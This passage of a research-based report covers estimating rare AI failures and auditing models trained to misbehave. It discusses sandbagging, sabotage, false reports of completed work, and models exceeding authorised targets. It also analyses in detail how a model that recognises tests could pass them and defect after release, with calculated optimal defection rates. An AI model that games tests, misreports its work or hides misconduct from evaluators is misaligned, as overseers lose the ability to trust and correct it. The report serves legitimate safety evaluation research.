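where μ is the true failure rate. The sum becomes very large if the original gives some harmful answer much more readily than the copy does. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer, plain instructions and instructions disguised as fiction.

| | Plain | Disguised as fiction |
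|---|---|---|
| Probability in the original | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Probability in the unsafe copy | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Weight of each answer | 0.0001 | 5 |

The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In 99.5% of runs with 500 samples, the copy produces no disguised instructions, and the tester's estimate is about half the true rate. In the other 0.5%, a single disguised answer raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average, but its standard deviation is seven times the true rate, which is larger than it would be from sampling the original 500 times. Repeating the run would probably not reveal the problem, because most runs would give the same wrong estimate.

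*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage and notes that it gets worse as outputs get longer, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities at every token. Suppose those probabilities typically differ by 10% at each token, in either direction at random. Over 1,000 tokens, the weights typically vary by a factor of about 24. Over 10,000 tokens, which an AI agent can easily produce in one task, they vary by a factor of about 22,000.

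Yang and colleagues instead train the copy to make the rare event more likely. If the importance weights become unstable, the training keeps the copy closer to the original. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs needs no examples of the event to start from. It worked on more than 300 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, at rates as low as one in a billion. For simple events rarer than 1 in 10 million, such as a particular token appearing in the text, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included in the comparison.

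For GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for those events were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. A developer would therefore need an estimate below about 1 in 16 million to be reasonably confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in a million.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid building a copy. They give each possible text a score φ and sample texts in proportion to

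e^(−λφ) × p(x),

where the number λ sets how strongly the sampling favours extreme scores. To find such texts, a program repeatedly cuts a text at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that produces the right proportions. Combining samples for several values of λ then gives the probabilities under the original model. The team tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, asking how often it produces text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none of them, probably because small rewrites seldom lead from an ordinary text to a very different one.

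### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another approach divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are increasingly severe events, each included in the one before, then

P(F₃) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₂).

A probability of 1 in 1,000 can be the product of three probabilities of 1 in 10, each of which is easy to measure.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies this idea in a method called RareTrap. The method needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. The paper uses it to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long or repetitive answer, which wastes computing power. The next table shows the stages for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting.

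| Answer length | Share of the stage's prompts that reach it | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% | 10% |
| 1,719 tokens | 10% | 1% |
| 8,118 tokens | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 tokens | 33.5% | 0.0335% |

At each stage, the program keeps the prompts with the longest answers and makes small changes to them. It accepts a change only if the new answer is still long enough for that stage. The program used 3,700 prompts to estimate that about 1 in 3,000 random prompts leads to an answer of 20,000 tokens. Testing 3,700 random prompts would produce only about one such answer. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1 in 76, and in nearly all of those cases the model used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no text.

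Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four cases, and RareTrap's average estimates fell within the margin of error each time. They do not claim that it is accurate for rates far below those they could check this way.

A related method applies the stages within each answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers to the same prompt and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm and drop some of the others, adjusting each answer's weight in the estimate to compensate. Suppose 2 of 100 equally weighted partial answers look dangerous. The program replaces these two with 50 copies, which split their combined weight of 2% into 0.04% each. If ten of the copies end in harm, they add 0.4 percentage points to the estimated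 failure rate.

The original model generates all the text, so this method does not depend on how well an unsafe copy imitates that model. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average even if the program picks the wrong answers to copy, though bad picks make it less precise. They use the model's internal signals to judge which answers look dangerous, so the tester needs access to those signals.

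### Estimates from a model's internal signals

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimation methods on events whose probabilities had already been measured. In each event, a random input made one particular token the model's top choice for the next token. Wu and Hilton had measured the probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion inputs through three very small models. These measurements are rough at the lower end, where they rely on about four occurrences of each event.

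Methods that searched for inputs and reweighted them often found none that triggered the rarest events, so they estimated the probability as zero, which a developer might mistake for evidence of safety. An older method works on activations (the model's internal signals). It splits the activations for each input into two parts and combines parts from different inputs, so n examples become n². This method never gave an estimate of zero but tended to overestimate, probably because it treats the two parts as independent.

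Parulekar and Liu's own method moves in stages through possible activations towards those that would produce the token. Its estimates were less biased than those of the older activation method but varied more. It was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method did better because its errors were usually overestimates. The choice between them therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as does the choice of a cutoff.

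Some activations the program reaches may not correspond to any possible text, so Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification.

### Where the queries come from

Each estimate applies only to a particular set of inputs, and these differ greatly between the methods.

| Method | Inputs | What the tester needs | Range tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
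| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Computer-written queries or system prompts | Elicitation probabilities | Up to 1,000 times more queries than in the test | Misses failures that show no earlier trend |
| Steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | One query at a time | Model weights and examples of harm | About 1 in 10,000 | The copy may miss some kinds of harm |
| Trained copy (Yang and colleagues) | One query at a time | Model weights and a training signal | 1 in a billion, in small models | The copy may miss some kinds of harm |
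| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Random 40-token prompts | Answers only | About 1 in 4,000 | Needs a measure of partial failure |
| Staged activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Random, unconnected tokens | Internal signals | 1 in a billion, for one token in tiny models | Activations may match no real text |

The choice of inputs can affect estimates more than the choice of method. RareTrap generates its prompts with the help of a second, usually smaller model, and replacing that model changed some estimates more than 50-fold. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

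Even an estimate for a realistic query may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had about one chance in a million of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, while its most effective rewording had a 19% chance. The team then used estimates for 30% of the requests to predict the worst case among the rest, with good results. But the random split would have put versions of the same request in both groups, making prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

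Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use more realistic inputs. They ran a new model on conversations like those it would have after release, and found that its rate of misbehaviour predicted the later rate in real use. But Eshra and colleagues point out that this kind of simulation still counts failures directly, so it becomes imprecise when they are very rare. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes a staged method that assumes a known share of users are attackers. Its answer depends on an estimate of that share, another uncertain base rate.

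The program that decides which answers are harmful adds its own errors to the estimate. Suppose a model fails once in a million answers, and the program wrongly labels one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful. The measured failure rate will be about 1 in 10,000, and 99% of the apparent failures will be false. The teams that estimated rates as low as one in a billion avoided this problem by choosing events that a computer can recognise exactly, such as the appearance of a token, but sabotage is much harder to recognise.

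### Catastrophic acts remain untested

None of these studies tested its method on a deliberate catastrophic action. Jones and colleagues came closest by asking models questions about power-seeking and self-copying, but choosing an answer is very different from carrying out a plan. They acknowledge that the answers may not reflect what a model would do in more open-ended situations. Yang and colleagues say their work was motivated by agents that delete a company's database or make irreversible payments, but their experiments measured features of short texts.

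Staged methods need a measure of how close the model came to failing. If failure means writing a 20,000-token answer, a 19,000-token answer is clearly close, but a model that did not delete a database may have shown no sign that it might. The ideal measure would be the probability, at each point in the task, that the model will eventually fail. Yang and colleagues note that at the start of the task, this probability is what the tester is trying to estimate. Importance sampling needs an unsafe copy of the model that would commit sabotage in the same ways as the original, which is hard to check if the tester has never seen the original commit sabotage.

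These methods may also be poorly suited to finding deliberate misconduct. Most of the sampling methods hold the query fixed and estimate how often chance variation in the model's wording leads to harm. Suppose a model sabotages its work nine times in ten when it discovers that its developer plans to replace it, and never otherwise. If it discovers this in one task in 10 million, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 11 million, but the correct estimate for an ordinary query is zero. Testers first have to find the situation that triggers the sabotage. Once they include it in the test, ten ordinary samples would almost certainly reveal the sabotage, unless the model recognises the test and behaves well.

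## Checking whether the tests would catch a misbehaving AI

A clean record is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed at least one test. To measure that probability, called the tests' sensitivity, researchers need to test dangerous models, but nobody has a collection of AI systems that have caused catastrophes. Researchers therefore train models to misbehave and check whether investigators or automatic detectors can identify them, much as polygraph researchers staged mock crimes.

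### Audits of models trained to misbehave

In an auditing exercise, one team trains the models and another investigates them without knowing which ones misbehave. If some of the models are harmless, the exercise also measures false positives.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on detecting sandbagging. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities by doing worse on a test than it could, so a developer testing for dangerous skills would underestimate it. Two of the five models in the exercise hid their abilities. The other three were harmless, although two had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious.

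The investigators first spent 160 hours reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining internal signals. They caught one of the two sandbagging models but also flagged all three harmless ones. The only model they thought fit to release was the sandbagging model they had missed.

They then had another 80 hours in which they could also retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer revealed the model they had missed, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other one and still flagged two harmless models. Later analysis suggested that they would probably have caught both with more time. However, retraining also improved some harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend retraining as a precaution because it can restore hidden abilities without the developer first having to decide which models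 are hiding them.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise at Anthropic in which investigators did much better. Three of the five models had been trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. He was more than 97% confident that each of the three was a saboteur, and less than 50% confident that either harmless model was.

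The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A screen for rare misconduct therefore needs to preserve its most extreme results.

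The exercise was also easier than a real audit might be. The saboteurs had no training in hiding their sabotage, and Treutlein and colleagues did not test whether a model could escape detection by recognising that it was being audited.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used far more models. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

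| Exercise | Misbehaving models identified | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, before retraining | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with retraining | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, researcher with automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic investigator | 35.5% of attempts | none included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, with the best extra tool | 58% of attempts | none included |

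The first two exercises are too small to give reliable error rates. Catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%, and flagging neither of two harmless models is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 78%. By the rule of three, an audit would have to test about 300 harmless models without a false flag to show that its false-positive rate is below 1%.

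*AuditBench* has enough models to compare tools but cannot show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. The investigator must always make ten guesses, so it would make ten about a harmless model too. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to confess to faults they did not have. The investigator's success rate fell to 22.3% with that tool, partly because the investigator followed up the false confessions.

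### Deception probes

A deception probe looks for signs of lying in a model's internal signals. In early work, Anthropic found that a probe could tell almost perfectly which prompts would make a specially trained model write insecure code. Anthropic said it was an open question whether a probe would do as well on deception that arose naturally.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on false reports that nobody had trained the models to make. They gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and put them under pressure, for example by making a tool fail. Another AI model then compared each model's account of its work with the record of its actions. Of the runs this judge could assess, between 0% and 24.8% contained misleading accounts, depending on the model tested. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its email searches and deleted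 nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the emails the user wanted removed.

The researchers replayed transcripts through a second model and applied the probe to that model's internal signals, not to those of the model that had made the false report. The probe's accuracy index, A, was 0.979 for explicit falsehoods, but its sensitivity at strict cutoffs was much lower than a reader might expect from that figure.

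| False-positive rate per turn | Runs with a falsehood that the probe caught | Honest runs flagged if false flags fall in the same few runs | Honest runs flagged if false flags are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 1% | 15% |
| 2% | 57% | 2% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 56% |

The last two columns are calculated. Zhang and colleagues counted false positives per turn (one step of a task) but detections per run. Runs averaged 16 turns, so an honest run had many chances to trigger a false flag.

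If scores followed bell curves, a test with an A of 0.979 would catch about 71% of offenders at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the probe caught 19%. Screening for rare misconduct requires a strict cutoff, so the sensitivity at that cutoff matters more than A. If one run in 1,000 contained a falsehood, less than 3% of the probe's flags at the middle cutoff would be correct, even in the more favourable case.

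These figures come from only 37 runs that an AI judge labelled as containing falsehoods. A wider detector that also looked for concealment and evasive wording caught 36% of misleading runs at the middle cutoff. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that lie detectors often fail on a different type of lie from the one they were developed for, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. A probe that detects false claims about deleted emails may therefore miss a model that is hiding a plan.

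### Whether trained-in misconduct resembles the real thing

Measuring a test's sensitivity on models trained to misbehave has the same weakness as measuring it on convicted leakers, because the available offenders may be easier or harder to catch than the ones the test is meant to find.

Misbehaviour deliberately trained into a model could be easier or harder to detect than misbehaviour that arises on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model in one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in its internal signals, whereas misconduct that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Anthropic's saboteur models also misbehaved in some programming work unrelated to the company, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so the models did not have to reason about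 it. A model that had to work out when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to attempts to expose it, which the trained models could not do.

In *AuditBench*, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, it identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It identified 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. The best tool reached 86.6% on one of the easier groups, but in the hardest group no tool improved on the basic investigator by more than 2.1 percentage points.

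A developer that doesn't know which group its model resembles should use a range of sensitivities. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and the audit wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. A pass then lowers the chance of danger to 0.8% if the audit's sensitivity is 87%, but only to 4.4% if its sensitivity is 22%.

Checking a test against naturally occurring misconduct, such as the false reports that Zhang and colleagues collected, avoids the problem of artificial training. But these offences are common and minor, and a test that catches them may not catch sabotage. Researchers can study grave misconduct in models trained to commit it, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

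### If the model can tell it is being tested

A test with well-chosen questions can still fail if the model has test recognition, the ability to tell a test from real use. Such a model could behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a simple model. A company runs an AI programming assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses if it passes them all. Before testing, there is an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it has aims its developer would not want. An aligned assistant always writes secure code. A misaligned one prefers to "defect" by inserting security flaws, and the company notices every defection in a test.

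Suppose first that a misaligned assistant defects in 1% of tasks, whether or not they are tests. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. An aligned assistant always passes, so a clean record lowers the odds of misalignment from 1:1 to about 1:23,000.

If a misaligned assistant can recognise every test, it can behave perfectly in all 1,000 and still defect frequently afterwards. Aligned and misaligned assistants are then both certain to pass, so a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay even, however many tests are run.

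In the third case, the assistant cannot distinguish tests from use but knows that both exist. It must therefore choose one defection rate, p, for all tasks. Defecting more often gains more after release but makes release less likely. If it gains one unit from each defection in use and nothing from anything else, its expected gain is

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000 × p.

This is greatest when p = 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing and, if released, defects about ten times on average. Passing lowers the probability that it is misaligned from 50% to 27%.

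Doubling the number of tests would hardly change the 37%, because the assistant would adapt by halving its defection rate. The extra tests would still limit the harm, because the assistant would defect about five times instead of ten.

That is less reassuring if a single defection would be a catastrophe. Suppose the assistant needs to succeed only once, so that it maximises the chance of passing the tests and then defecting at least once:

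(1 − p)^1000 × [1 − (1 − p)^10,000].

The AI's best defection rate is then about 1 in 4,200. At that rate, it has a 79% chance of passing the tests and a 91% chance of defecting at least once after release, so it has a 72% chance of succeeding at both. Even if the company ran as many tests as there would be uses, the AI could still succeed 25% of the time.

The result also depends on the assistant's goals. By Kovařík and colleagues' formula for the original case, if the assistant values each honestly completed task more than about a thousandth as much as a defection, its best defection rate is zero. It would then behave well as long as it could not tell tests from use, and the tests would never reveal that it was misaligned.

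### Recognising only some tasks

A real model will probably recognise some situations as tests or real use, but not others. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that occasionally sees an unmistakable clue about whether it is being tested. If these clues are common in real use, the assistant can behave well until one shows that it isn't being tested and then defect, so the company cannot catch it however many tests it runs. If the clues appear mainly in tests, the assistant may defect whenever it doesn't see one, and a test without a clue can catch it.

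Suppose one real task in 100 contains a clue that it is real, and the tests contain no such clues. An assistant that gains only from defecting then does best by waiting for a clue. It passes every test and defects about 100 times in 10,000 uses. Waiting remains the best plan as long as at least one real task in about 1,000 contains such a clue.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Average defections in 10,000 uses |
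|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in 1% of all tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | up to 10,000 |
| Recognises nothing, gains from every defection | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises nothing, needs one success | 79% | 44% | 2.4 |
| Recognises one real task in 100 | 100% | 50% | 100 |

Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating such simple models as descriptions of reality. The assistant in their model calculates its best strategy exactly, which current AI systems may not do. The company in the model also never overlooks a defection, whereas a real AI system might cause harm that looks like an honest mistake.

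The case in the second row still limits what a developer can conclude from a clean record. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of recognising a whole series of tests, passing them can at best reduce the odds of danger to 30% of what they were. A 50% chance of danger would fall only to 23%, whether the series had 1,000 tests or a million. Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts a single strategy once it detects a test, this limits the total evidence that all the tests can provide.

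### How well current models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked whether each came from a test. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on an accuracy index, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

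A model could evade detection without recognising every test, by misbehaving only on the few tasks it was most confident were real. Under the bell-curve assumption, a model with an A of 0.89 could use a cutoff so strict that it mistook only one test in 100,000 for real use, and still recognise about 0.6% of real tasks. In Kovařík and colleagues' scenario, it would have a 1% chance of being caught in the tests and would defect about 57 times after release. The bell curve is unreliable at such extremes, so these figures only illustrate how little recognition could be enough.

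Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly, which is probably more than they do unprompted. The researchers also had to assume that the models answered honestly. The real conversations they used came from public collections that may not resemble any company's traffic.

A developer can instead look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test, but many models recognise tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose weights are public. In each, the internal signals distinguished test prompts from real ones with an A above 0.7 at the best layer (a layer is one stage of the model's processing). This figure is somewhat inflated because the best layer was chosen after seeing the results. When the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times each,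 at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed the test. Prompts that the internal signals marked as most test-like were hardly more likely to produce such a sign.

Developers report high rates of test recognition in their newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested. Anthropic described Mythos 5's rates of test recognition as significant and noted that the model did not always say when it recognised a test. Transformer, an AI newsletter, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to mention being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether it was aligned.

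### What developers do about test recognition

Some developers withhold or qualify test results they no longer trust. In the safety report for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to publish full results for a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. The model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not think the model's behaviour in them was representative.

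In a test based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Either better training or better test recognition could explain the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, revised six days after publication) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that such results should be read alongside the findings on test recognition. The caution is justified, because Astra also mentioned being tested more often than Sol did.

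Researchers can also alter the internal signals associated with a model's recognition that it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which doing so changed safety-relevant behaviour. If a model behaves worse once the signal is suppressed, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. If its behaviour stays the same, that is weaker evidence of safety, because the researchers may have altered the wrong signal. Strong alterations can also damage the model, and in Heidari and colleagues' experiments some made one model return empty answers.

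Developers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult requests drawn from actual use. In one version of this method, the developer takes a real conversation, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that such conversations still carried traces of the model that had written the earlier answers, even after the nine most recent messages had been replaced. This doesn't prove that a new model would recognise the test, but it shows that real conversations can still contain clues.

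Tests built from real use also rarely include an opportunity for a catastrophic act. A developer can add one to a real conversation, but the addition may reveal to the AI that it is being tested.
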